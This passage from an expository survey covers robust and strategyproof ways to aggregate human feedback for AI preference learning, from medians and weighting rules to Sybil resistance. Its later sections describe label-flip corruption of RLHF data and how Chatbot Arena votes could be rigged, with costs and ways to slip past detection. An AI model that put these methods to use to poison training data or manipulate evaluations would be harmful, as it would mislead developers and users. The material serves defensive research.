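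Both papers compare the system with one that had followed the most accurate labeler from the start. Over $T$ rounds with $N$ labelers, the total extra squared error is at most $3\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$, so the average per round falls towards zero. Hao and Duan suggest weekly rounds. With 100 labelers, the bound after 100 weeks is still about 0.46 per round, whereas reporting 50% every time gives an error of 0.25. The bound doesn't fall below 0.25 until the seventh year. In simulations, the method did better than its bound.

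The incentive result assumes that labelers want weight for its own sake, but in practice people want influence in order to use it. A labeler could be accurate for months and then lie about a question they care about, and in the last round they have no future weight to lose. By then the weights may be very uneven. In the 2026 paper's simulation of five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds.

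Even a labeler who only wants influence may gain by misreporting, because influence depends on their share of the total weight and the proof covers only the size of their own weight. Suppose two labelers have equal weights, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and one of them reports 90%. If the other believes the probability is 60%, they get the largest expected share by reporting about 58%. The distortion is small here, but reporting truthfully is no longer exactly the best strategy.

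This focus on weight also explains why the 2024 paper claims that taking the median is not truthful. Labelers in that paper's model want their own report to be the median, even if that moves the result away from what they prefer. The median remains strategyproof when people care about the result, as in the shared room. The 2026 paper criticises the median only for failing to give full weight to the most accurate worker.

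### When there is no right answer

The 2026 paper applies the method to questions of fact, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is free. A navigation company can later check traffic reports against road sensors. Hao and Duan also show that if such a check records the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, a worker's best report differs from their true belief by at most $\varepsilon$.

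The 2024 paper treats customers' preferences as the truth and assumes that labelers expect customers to share their tastes. A labeler who knows that customers' tastes differ gains more weight by predicting those tastes than by reporting their own. That is reasonable if the company hired the labelers to predict what customers want. The system is then learning the customers' preferences, and customers may have their own reasons to exaggerate.

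If the labelers are the principals, weighting by accuracy can take away most of a minority's influence. Suppose customers choose the formal answer 70% of the time, and 30% of labelers prefer the informal one. Each labeler honestly and correctly reports their own taste as a certainty. Those who prefer formal answers have an average error of 0.3, and the others 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and many comparisons per round, the minority's share of the total weight falls from 30% to about 7% after 20 rounds and to 0.5% after 50.

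Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that preference labels usually have no true answer to check, because people can legitimately disagree. The finished model's performance is also a poor check on individual labelers, since it can only be measured late and reflects the work of many people. They propose monitoring each labeler's self-consistency and basing bonuses on it. This avoids penalising unusual tastes, but they designed it for a different problem. In their model, a labeler either considers a comparison carefully or saves effort by answering at random.

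A bonus for consistency alone could encourage exaggeration. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeler who mildly prefers an answer and picks it 73% of the time would make the same choice twice in only about 61% of repeated comparisons. A labeler who always picks it, as if the preference were strong, would be consistent every time and collect the full bonus.

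## How far do robust aggregation rules limit one person's influence?

Costs and payments keep people honest only if a designer can attach them to false reports. A designer can instead limit how far any report, true or false, can move the result. The median does this in the shared room, where three people want 2, 3 and 7. The person who wants 7 could move the median from 3 only by reporting less than 3, which would take it further from 7.

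### The median on one scale

Even when everyone is honest, the median can produce a higher total squared loss than averaging. At the median brightness of 3, the squared losses are 1, 0 and 16. Their total is 17, compared with 14 for averaging honest reports, and is no better than the total for averaging with one exaggerator. If a person's loss is the plain distance from their ideal, however, the median does better than averaging, with a total of 5 compared with 6.

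The economist Hervé Moulin analysed such rules in 1980. He assumed that preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one ideal and likes a result less the further it lies from that ideal on either side. Under this assumption, the median is strategyproof, and no group can misreport together in a way that benefits every member.

When the number of people is even, there are two middle reports, and averaging them lets one person shift the result by exaggerating. If four people want 2, 3, 7 and 8, the average of the middle two is 5. The person who wants 7 can report 10, which makes 3 and 8 the middle reports and raises the result to 5.5. Moulin solved this by adding fictitious voters, whose reports the operator fixes in advance. With one fictitious report of 5, the median is 5 whether that person reports 7 or 10.

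Fictitious reports can also remove the incentive to exaggerate in the lawn example, where averaging led people who wanted 0.2 and 0.6 to show 0 and 1. The median of 0.2, 0.6 and a fictitious 0.5 is 0.5, the same result as averaging 0 and 1, but neither person gains by exaggerating, so the robot learns what they really want. With $n$ people, the median of their honest reports and $n-1$ evenly spaced fictitious ones equals the result that strategic voting would produce under averaging.

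### Several features at once

Most systems have to set more than one feature. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle report for each feature separately. If a person's total loss is the sum of their losses on the separate features, each feature is its own vote on a single scale, and nobody acting alone can gain by misreporting. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1984 result by Kim and Roush that, for two features, every strategyproof rule that treats people alike and responds continuously to their reports is a version of the coordinate-wise median.

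The separate medians may not combine into a valid result, though. Suppose a system divides a budget among three projects, and each of three people wants to spend everything on a different one. Each project then gets one report of 1 and two of 0, so its median share is 0 and the system spends nothing.

Preference learners face a further difficulty because they take the median of people's weights, not of their ideal results. Suppose a model can give either a detailed answer or a brief one. Three labelers put weights of 6, 2 and 3 on detail and 4, 8 and 2 on brevity. The median weights are 3 for detail and 4 for brevity, so the model gives the brief answer. Labeler 1 can change this by reporting a weight of 0 on brevity. The median weight on brevity then falls to 2, and the model gives the detailed answer. Labeler 1 gets an answer they value at 6 instead of 4, but the total value for all three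 labelers falls from 14 to 11.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues built an RLHF method around the coordinate-wise median. An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that best explains a labeler's choices. The method has four steps:

1. Fit each labeler's weights separately, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, large enough to contain the weights behind that labeler's choices with high probability.
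3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's confidence set and take the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible pick gives a range of plausible medians.
4. Calculate how well each policy would do under the least favourable plausible median, and choose the policy with the best worst case.

Suppose three labelers have estimated weights of −1, 0.5 and 2 on formality, and the model's formality can be set anywhere from −1 to 1. If each estimate could be wrong by up to 0.3, the plausible medians run from 0.2 to 0.8. These are all positive, so the model becomes as formal as possible. If each estimate could be wrong by up to 0.6, the plausible medians run from −0.1 to 1.1. Moving in either direction might then do harm, so the model's formality stays at 0.

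That caution gives labelers a reason to exaggerate. The second labeler likes formality a little, but the model uses none. By labeling as if their weight were 1, they raise the lowest plausible median to 0.4, and the model becomes fully formal. If the learner knew everyone's weights exactly, exaggerating would gain nothing, because only the sign of the median would matter. A labeler who likes formality already pushes the median up as far as one person can, and reporting a dislike could only push it down.

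Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ gains no more from misreporting than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of labelers, $n$ the number of comparisons each labeler makes, and $C$ a constant. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

The coverage term, $\kappa_i$, measures how poorly labeler $i$'s comparisons test the features that a policy could change. If only one comparison in 100 is between answers that differ in caution, the estimated weight on caution is about ten times less precise than if all of them were, and $\kappa_i$ grows in proportion. Ordinary guarantees for RLHF on a fixed dataset need good coverage only of the best policy, but here the data must cover every policy, because a lie could lead the system to any of them. Labelers' choices cannot worsen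 their own coverage, which depends only on the answers the designer asks them to compare. If honesty only has to be a good choice when everyone else is honest, the data need to cover only the policy that honest labels produce.

The constant $C$ can be large. In the proof it grows roughly as $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the highest score an answer can get. For a maximum score of 5, that factor is about 150, and offsetting it would take over 20,000 times as many comparisons. People with very strong preferences choose the same way almost every time, so it is hard to tell from their labels exactly how strong those preferences are.

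### What happens to total welfare

A second theorem bounds the welfare that the group loses compared with the best policy:

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+C_2\,k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\kappa^{*}$ is the coverage of the best policy by the labeler whose data cover it least. The first term is the loss from using a median where maximizing welfare requires an average. The second is the loss from estimating weights from limited data, and it includes a factor of $k$, the number of labelers. To keep this term the same when the number of labelers rises from 10 to 100, each of them has to make about 100 times as many comparisons. The factor may be an artefact of the proof, because if every labeler's estimated weight on a feature is within 0.1 of their true weight, the median of the estimates is within 0.1 of the median of the true weights, no matter how many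 labelers there are.

The first term has a more serious problem, because its proof relies on the median of many people's weights approaching their average. This is true of symmetric preferences but not of lopsided ones. Suppose 60% of labelers have a weight of −1 on formality and 40% have a weight of 5. The average weight is 1.4, so the best policy is fully formal, with an average benefit of 1.4 per person. The median is −1, so using it makes the model fully informal, with an average benefit of −1.4 per person. Recruiting more labelers does not close this gap, so the welfare bound cannot hold as stated for preferences like these.

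Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that exaggeration cannot reduce welfare under their method, because labelers exaggerate only to protect the true sign of their preferences from estimation error. This argument can also fail when preferences are lopsided. If the first of the three labelers above had a weight of −3 on formality, the weights would total −0.5. The second labeler's exaggeration would then move the model from neutral to formal and reduce total welfare by 0.5.

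Both theorems assume that the achievable policies fill a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension for each feature. The model must be able to raise or lower its average level of any feature without affecting the others. With ten features, all 1,024 combinations of high and low must be possible. This is easier because a model can vary its answers from question to question, but some features inevitably conflict. In the example of detailed and brief answers, labeler 1 could gain by lying because the model couldn't provide both. The box assumption is also why the $1/k$ limit on strategyproof methods doesn't apply here, since the proof of that limit uses options that exclude one another.

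Even without a box, the median blocks some serious attacks. In the earlier bullet-point example, nine of the ten labelers have a weight of 0 on bullet points, so the median is 0 whatever the tenth reports.

With a box and exact weights, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The model provides more of a feature if most labelers like it and less if most dislike it. This closely resembles voting by issues, with features in place of questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that the difference between pooled RLHF and voting by issues shrinks exponentially as labelers' preferences grow stronger.

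### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each person's report as a single point in the space of features and picks the result with the smallest total distance to all the points. It is as if each person pulled the result towards their report with the same force, however far away the report is, until the pulls balanced. Under averaging, the force grows with distance, so one person can drag the result anywhere. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that even a coordinated minority cannot do this to the geometric median. Unlike the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median also stays among the reports, so in the budget example each project gets a third of the money.

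People can still gain by misreporting the direction of their ideal, even though reporting a more distant point no longer adds force. El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with three people, one of whom has an ideal so far to the right that they always pull due right. Three equal pulls balance only at angles of 120 degrees to one another, so the result must lie on a particular line through the second person's report. The third person can slide the result along that line by changing their own report. When they are honest, the direction from the result to their ideal is at 60 degrees to the line. A well-chosen lie moves the result to the point on the line nearest their ideal, which is about 13% closer.

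El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule $\alpha$-strategyproof if honesty never leaves the result more than $1+\alpha$ times as far from a person's ideal as their best lie would. They prove that the geometric median does not, in general, meet this definition for any value of $\alpha$, so there is no general limit on the factor by which a person can reduce that distance by lying.

They also prove a more encouraging result for large populations whose reports follow a smooth distribution over at least five features. The limit on the gain then depends on how evenly people disagree. Around the geometric median, the total distance curves upwards more sharply in some directions than in others. If $\Lambda$ is the ratio of the sharpest curve to the gentlest, the value of $\alpha$ that the theorem guarantees is at least

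$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}}-1.$$

This is 0 when people disagree equally in all directions, 0.25 when $\Lambda$ is 4, and about 4 when $\Lambda$ is 100.

A gain by a factor of five may cover only a tiny distance. The region one voter can reach shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of voters, and a voter can make a large relative gain only if their ideal lies in a very specific place near that region. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice. In their simulation of 500,000 reports on two features, strategic gains grew as the reports became more stretched along one feature. However, they gave 5,000 strategic voters the same target, so the simulation measures what a bloc with 1% of the vote can gain rather than what one person can.

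El-Mhamdi and colleagues are more worried about what happens if everybody is strategic. Where people are deeply divided, the opposing pulls stay nearly balanced as the result moves, so one extra pull shifts it further than it would on a feature where people broadly agree. People can therefore gain more influence by emphasising the most divisive feature in their reports. If many do so, the reports become even more spread out along that feature, which strengthens the incentive for everyone else. People with views on a chatbot's politics, length and tone might end up reporting only about politics. The paper's proof suggests that this cycle is possible, but the paper doesn't prove that it occurs.

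People who care most about the divisive feature have the most to gain. As a remedy, the paper proposes rescaling the features before taking the geometric median, so that pulls along divisive features count for less. The right scale depends on how much a voter cares about each feature, so no single scale can suit voters who care about different things. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable scale always exists, even for a single kind of voter, and how to compute it.

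### Few scores on different scales

Medians work well only when there are enough honest reports about every item the system judges. On a video platform, most people rate a tiny fraction of the videos, and some videos have no honest ratings. If a single malicious user rates one of those videos, that rating is the median.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) defines a guarantee that does not depend on most users being honest. A voting rule has Lipschitz resilience $L$ if removing any one person's scores changes the result for each item by at most $L$. Together, $F$ malicious people can shift an item's result by at most $F \times L$. Neither the average nor the ordinary median has this property, however large $L$ is.

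Their basic tool is a regularised median, which gives an item the score

$$\arg\min_{z}\;\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_{n}|z-\theta_n|,$$

where $\theta_n$ is the score from person $n$. The second term alone would give the median. The first acts like a spring that holds the result near 0 until enough people pull it away. If $L$ is 0.1 and one person gives an item a score of 10, the result is 0.1. If 50 people give it a 10, the result is 5, and it takes 100 people to bring the result to 10.

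People also use scales differently, and if each person has rated different items, a designer can't make their scores comparable just by stretching them to the same range. Suppose all viewers agree that four films deserve −2, −1, 1 and 2. One group has seen only the first three films and scores them −3, −2 and 0. The other has seen only the last three and scores them 0, 4 and 6. Stretching each person's scores to a 0–1 range gives 0, 1/3 and 1 for the first group and 0, 2/3 and 1 for the second. The third film gets a 1 from the first group and the fourth film gets a 1 from the second, although everyone agrees that the fourth is better.

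Allouah and colleagues' algorithm, Mehestan, starts with this stretching and then uses the films that both groups have seen to correct it:

1. It compares the gap between shared films. The second and third films are 2/3 apart for both groups, so neither group's scores need further stretching.
2. It compares the levels. The second group's scores for the shared films are 1/3 lower, so the algorithm shifts the groups' scores until they match.
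3. It takes the regularised median for each film.

Apart from the pull towards 0, the films end up with scores equivalent to 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3, which have the same proportions as the scores everyone agrees on. To stop malicious users distorting other people's scales, the algorithm calculates the corrections with an average that clips extreme values. The clipping range widens as more people contribute.

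Resilience comes at the expense of participation. Allouah and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers unanimous preferences exactly once each item has more than

$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest non-zero gap}}\right)^2$$

ratings, provided that any two people have given different scores to at least two of the same items. For the four films and $L=0.1$, this comes to 1,280 ratings per film, and halving $L$ doubles it. The formula is a sufficient condition, and fewer ratings may be enough.

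In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, setting $L$ to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everybody was honest and made the algorithm much more resistant to malicious voters. When ratings were extremely sparse, stretching each person's scores and taking the median worked better, because too few people had rated the same items. The honest voters all shared the same true preferences, and the malicious ones submitted identical random scores, so the simulations don't show how the method would handle real disagreement or a carefully planned attack.

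Lipschitz resilience limits a person's influence but does not by itself make honesty their best choice. For a single item, the regularised median limits influence and also makes honesty the best choice, because a person's effect depends only on whether their score is above or below the result. The full algorithm also uses people's scores to adjust other people's scales, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether it is strategyproof. They also treat the range of a person's scores as a matter of style, so someone who gives extreme scores because they care deeply ends up on the same scale as someone who does so out of habit.

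### When part of the data is hostile

Research on corruption-robust RLHF makes different assumptions about where bad reports come from. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an attacker inspects a finished dataset and alters the labels, answers or both in up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. They also assume that the remaining labels all follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a single true reward function.

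Their method tries to find the weights that best explain the most consistent $1-\varepsilon$ of the comparisons. It fits weights, drops the fraction $\varepsilon$ of comparisons that fit worst, refits to the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Like the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, it then allows for uncertainty by choosing a policy that does well in the worst case.

If the data cover every feature well, the bound on lost reward is nearly proportional to the corrupted share, $\varepsilon$. With weaker coverage, it is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, depending on the exact conditions. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 16% to 1% divides the first bound by about 16, the second by 4 and the third by only 2.

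When people disagree, this method can delete a legitimate minority's labels. Suppose 90 of 100 labelers choose the formal answer and 10 choose the informal one. A designer who sets $\varepsilon$ to 10% to guard against attackers will drop exactly those 10 labels, and the learner will conclude that everybody prefers formality. That conclusion is right if the 10 labels came from vandals, but if they came from principals, the method has disenfranchised them. Mandal and colleagues also bound only the harm that corrupted labels do, so a strategic labeler may still gain by misreporting.

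Later work extends this approach. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) combines it with privacy and allows corruption both when people produce labels and when the developer collects them. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a system that keeps learning from one comparison per round. If an attacker flips at most $C$ of $K$ labels, the bound on total loss has one term that grows as $\sqrt{K}$ and another that grows as $C$. Leaving other factors aside, 100 flipped labels in 10,000 rounds would add about as much to the bound as ordinary uncertainty does. If the designer cares only about the worst 10% of outcomes, each flipped label adds ten times as much.

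*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to a system with several principals. Each comparison has a label for each of $n$ players, and the method estimates each player's rewards separately. But its goal is a stable set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating, rather than one joint objective. The error bounds grow in proportion to $n$, and the versions that aim for a full equilibrium are too slow to run in practice.

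*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) covers direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The paper describes defences against targeted attacks on a fixed dataset as missing from the literature. It lists the work of Mandal and colleagues among defences against random noise, but this understates their method, which already allows for an attacker who chooses what to change.

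### What an intense minority loses

A rule that limits the influence of extreme reports also limits the influence of people who truthfully report extreme preferences. In a group of 100 with the lopsided preferences described above, 60 people give formality a weight of −1 and 40 give it a weight of 5. The median is −1, so the 40 people's strong preference for formality doesn't affect the result.

One compromise is to cap the size of each report before averaging them. The table compares three rules when everyone reports honestly and when everyone exaggerates to 5 in their preferred direction.

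| Rule | Honest reports | Everyone exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.4 (formal) | −1.0 (informal) |
| Average with reports capped at 2 | 0.2 (formal) | −0.4 (informal) |
| Median | −1 (informal) | −5 (informal) |

The cap lets the strength of the minority's preferences have some effect on the result, but only while the majority reports honestly. Once everybody reports the maximum, the majority's preference wins under all three rules, because the size of a report no longer shows how much someone cares.

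How much the minority loses under the median therefore depends on how people would behave under averaging. If reports are capped at 5, the average still favours the formal model when up to 34 of the 60 mildly opposed people exaggerate fully. If 36 or more do, the average gives the same result as the median.

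## What do duplicate accounts add, and can they be stopped?

The rules in the previous section limit what each account can do, so they limit each person only if nobody has more than one account. In the shared room example, the person who wants 7 can move the median from 3 to 7 by opening two extra accounts, without exaggerating.

### How influence grows with the number of copies

Under averaging, a person can combine duplicate accounts with exaggeration. If their true preference is 7, three accounts that report it truthfully raise the average from 4 to 5.2, while three accounts that report 10 raise it to 7.

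Suppose the ideals of a larger group of honest people are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and someone adds duplicate accounts that all report 10. With $c$ duplicates for each honest account, the average is $(5+10c)/(1+c)$, and the median is $5(1+c)$ until it reaches 10.

| Copies per 100 honest accounts | Average | Median | Chance that a randomly drawn account is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0% |
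| 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 9% |
| 50 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 33% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 10 | 50% |

Copies move the median less when honest people roughly agree. If honest reports run only from 4 to 6, 50 copies per 100 honest accounts move the median to 5.5 and the average to 6.7. But once the copies outnumber the honest accounts, the median is whatever value the copies report.

If a rule draws one labeler at random, a cheat's chance of being chosen equals their share of the accounts, so there is no tipping point as they add duplicates. Pooled RLHF with deterministic labels works the same way on average. Lipschitz resilience limits the influence of each account separately, so a person can still gain influence with every duplicate they add.

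The right response again depends on who owns the accounts. A principal with three accounts is entitled to one vote, so the operator should merge them. If an outsider owns them, the operator should delete all three. In both cases, the operator first has to find out that the same person owns them.

### Rules that ignore copies

The computer scientist John Douceur described the problem in 2002 for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers deal with one another directly, and called it the Sybil attack. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, summarise his point that without an authority that checks identities, one participant can pose as any number of participants.

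A designer who can't check identities can look for a false-name-proof rule, under which no one benefits from using extra identities. Yokoo and colleagues introduced the idea in 2004 for auctions and similar problems, where people receive goods and make payments.

Payments alone don't make a rule false-name-proof. Under the VCG mechanism described earlier, labeler 1 had to pay 1/2 for pretending to dislike caution, which made the lie unprofitable. If labeler 1 tells the same lie from two accounts, reporting from each that answer $b$ is worth 3/4 and answer $a$ is worth nothing, $b$ wins by 3/2 to 1/2. Without either one of the accounts, $b$ would still win by 3/4 to 1/2, so neither account changes the result or has to pay. Labeler 1 gets an answer worth 3/4 for free, compared with 1/2 for reporting honestly from one account.

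*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) proves that, if people may rank the options in any order, no deterministic voting rule without payments has all three of these properties: nobody gains by submitting copies of their true vote, nobody does worse by voting than by staying away (participation), and the rule treats all the options alike (neutrality). The first property is weaker than full false-name-proofness.

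Suppose we add a copy of one person's ballot. The new result can't be better for that person, or they would gain by voting twice. It can't be worse for them either, or a second person with the same tastes would do better not to vote. So the copy changes nothing, and the result depends only on which rankings people submit, not on how many people submit each.

Suppose one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and the rule picks A. If the rule treats the answers alike, swapping their names should make it pick B. But after the swap there is still one ballot for each ranking, so the rule has to pick A again. With three or more answers, a cycle of rankings like A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B leads to the same contradiction. A deterministic rule with the first two properties must therefore favour some option in advance. With two answers, the favoured one wins whenever anybody supports it, even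 if 99 out of 100 people prefer the other.

Choosing at random keeps a rule neutral between options, but it can make the rule miss an option that everyone thinks is best. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a 2008 result by Vincent Conitzer, who found all the rules that treat people and options alike, encourage participation and are fully false-name-proof. With some fixed probability, such a rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one that everybody prefers, or tosses a coin if even one person disagrees. If everyone agrees that one of 100 answers is best, even a rule that never ignores the votes picks that answer only 2% of the time, because it must first draw it as one of the two options.

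More useful rules are possible if people's preferences take a limited form. Suppose a system decides on each feature separately, and people's views on one feature don't depend on the others. Fioravanti and Massó (2024) found that, to prevent manipulation, the system must include each feature either when one person votes for it or only when everyone does. A chatbot might add a safety warning if one user asks for it, or only if every user does. In the shared room, the operator could announce a target of 5 and change it only if everyone wants a higher number or everyone wants a lower one. The operator would then choose the report nearest to 5. Extra accounts can't help anyone under this rule, but if 99 people want 2 and one person wants 8, the brightness stays at 5.

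These rules resist duplicate accounts by ignoring how many people want something, which is a large part of what a shared preference learner is meant to find out. Wagman and Conitzer analysed the case where voting is costly. A rule can then give some weight to how many people support an option, as long as an extra vote gains its owner less than it costs. Whether this is practical depends on the price of an account.

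### Ratings for less than a cent

ERC-8004 is a protocol that gives AI agents identities on public blockchains and records ratings of them, so that potential customers can judge whether to trust an agent. Anyone can create a blockchain address and use it to rate an agent. The only restriction is that an agent's registered owner or operator can't rate it, but an owner can get around this by using a new address.

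In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. To find duplicate accounts, they flagged groups of reviewers whose first money came from the same address.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as duplicates | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
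| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Wallets funded from the same source don't necessarily have the same owner, since an employer could fund wallets for its staff. But Xiong and colleagues found that the largest groups rated long lists of agents with the same scores and labels, which looks more like software than independent customers. The flagged ratings didn't always raise scores. Among agents that still had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

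The protocol's built-in summary is a plain average of ratings, which can be as large as $10^{38}$. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to 0. Even if ratings were capped at 100, one more top rating would raise the median agent's average to 90.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed mean and capping the influence of each funder. The median alone would offer little protection. The average rated agent on Base has 4.3 ratings, so five fake ratings, costing about 1.4 cents in total, would form a majority. A cap per funder would make this harder, though an attacker could try to fund each address from a different source.

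Unlike a preference learner, this system publishes scores without training anything on them, and its ratings mix 0–5 and 0–100 scales, yes-or-no answers and dollar amounts. It is still useful evidence of what people do when accounts are nearly free and nobody checks them.

### Rigging a leaderboard of chatbots

Chatbot Arena is much closer to RLHF. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two randomly chosen models, and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to millions of these votes and ranks the models by score. It reveals the models' names only after the vote, so someone who wants to promote a model first has to recognise its answers.

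Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that a simple classifier that counts the words in an answer can tell whether it came from a given model, with over 95% accuracy for most models on well-chosen prompts. They then simulated an attack by adding votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones. The attacker voted only in comparisons where they recognised the target model.

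Moving the lowest-ranked model up four places took 381 votes. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127, though six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five took fewer than 1,000. Each model appears in only about 1% of comparisons, so casting the 3,127 votes required about 206,000 interactions with the site.

Huang and colleagues express the cost of such an attack as

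$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}},$$

where $N$ is the number of interactions, $m$ the number each account may make, and the $c$ terms are the costs of an account, an interaction and the classifier. Without any defences, the attacker needs one account, interactions are nearly free, and the total is about $440, the cost of the classifier. If each account could make only 100 interactions, the attack on first place would need 2,060 accounts. At 10 cents each, that is only $206, but at $5 each it is $10,300. Limits on each account therefore do little unless new accounts are also expensive.

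Making each interaction expensive may work better. If the site ignores votes on prompts it has seen before, the attacker has to train a classifier for each new prompt, at about $2.20 each or around $450,000 for the whole attack. A model's developer could avoid this expense by watermarking the model's answers and checking for the watermark instead.

Attackers can also use comparisons that don't involve the target. Bradley-Terry fits all the scores together, so a vote on almost any pair of models can be used to raise the target's rank. If the target ranks just below model X, for example, a false vote for model Y over X lowers X's score, and the target may overtake X. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this strategy with 20,000 rigged votes, little more than 1% of the total. It raised targets by about 10 places on average,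 compared with 4 for voting only on the target, and still gained 5 or 6 places when the target never appeared in the comparisons. These figures assume that the attacker knows which models are being compared, and errors in recognising them reduce the gain.

Min and colleagues tested three defences:

- **Suspending accounts that cast the same vote 100 times in a row.** This removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who always abstained when the target was absent. Such an attacker can avoid suspension by voting at random instead.
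- **Flagging accounts whose votes differ statistically from ordinary ones.** This caught random voting and one version of the new strategy. But when the attacker made about 20% of their votes ordinary ones, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain.
- **Discarding surprising votes.** If the site ignored every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, the new strategy still gained 6 or 7 places.

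The third defence also deletes the votes of honest people with unusual tastes, as the corruption-robust methods described earlier can.

Huang and colleagues extend the statistical test to catch attackers who use the public ranking to imitate ordinary voters. The site could publish slightly altered scores and look for accounts that follow the alterations. Larger alterations make attackers easier to catch but also make the published ranking less accurate.

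Both papers simulate attacks. Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. The site already had bot protection and rate limits, and it was adding logins and more tests to distinguish people from bots.

The attack could be easier on a preference learner that uses the same formula, because someone who wants a chatbot to be more formal can see which answer is formal without identifying the model that wrote it. However, the leaderboard gives each model a separate score, while a reward model must predict scores for new answers from their features. The number of votes needed to move a model up the leaderboard therefore doesn't show how many labels it would take to change a chatbot's behaviour.

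### Copies that avoid looking alike

If duplicate accounts behave identically, a system can look for accounts that are too similar. Tertulino and colleagues tested this in federated learning, where each participant trains a model on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a server, which combines them. Ten simulated hospitals trained a model on records of 546,028 admissions to predict which patients would die in hospital. From the tenth round of training, an attacker added fake hospitals.

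The defences tested included the coordinate-wise median, Krum and FoolsGold. Krum selects the one set of parameters closest to its nearest neighbours, and FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose past contributions are too similar. Unless stated otherwise, the results in the table are for tests with ten fake hospitals, half of the total. The score is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

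| Defence | Identical random parameters | Varied random parameters | Real records with reversed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 |
| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.897 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.464 (with only five fakes) | 0.892 |
| Identity check | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

When a third of the participants were fake and sent identical parameters, the median scored 0.892. When half were fake, the copies controlled the median. FoolsGold ignored identical copies even when they made up 60% of participants, but it failed when the attacker added a different random disturbance to each one. The fakes then resembled one another less than the real hospitals did, because the hospitals were all learning from similar patients. FoolsGold gradually shifted weight away from the real hospitals, and by round 26 five fakes had all of it.

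FoolsGold and Krum still worked against smaller disturbances, but the median failed against them when half of the participants were fake. An attacker who knew which defence the server used could choose the amount of variation accordingly.

The identity check accepted contributions only from hospitals with credentials from a trusted authority. It rejected every fake, which follows from the assumption that the authority is honest and nobody steals its signing key. It didn't protect against hospitals with valid credentials. When the two largest reversed their own outcomes, the score fell to 0.411 with averaging but stayed at 0.893 when the server took the median after checking identities. The check kept fakes from becoming a majority, and the median limited the harm from the minority of real hospitals that were dishonest.

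Predictions of deaths can be right or wrong, so honest hospitals should largely agree once they have enough data. Honest users of a preference learner can disagree, and they can also be very similar. For example, two thousand users who all prefer short answers may leave almost identical records. A system that gives similar records less weight would treat this popular opinion as fraud, while a careful attacker could avoid the penalty by making two thousand duplicate accounts look different from one another.

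### Checking who is behind an account

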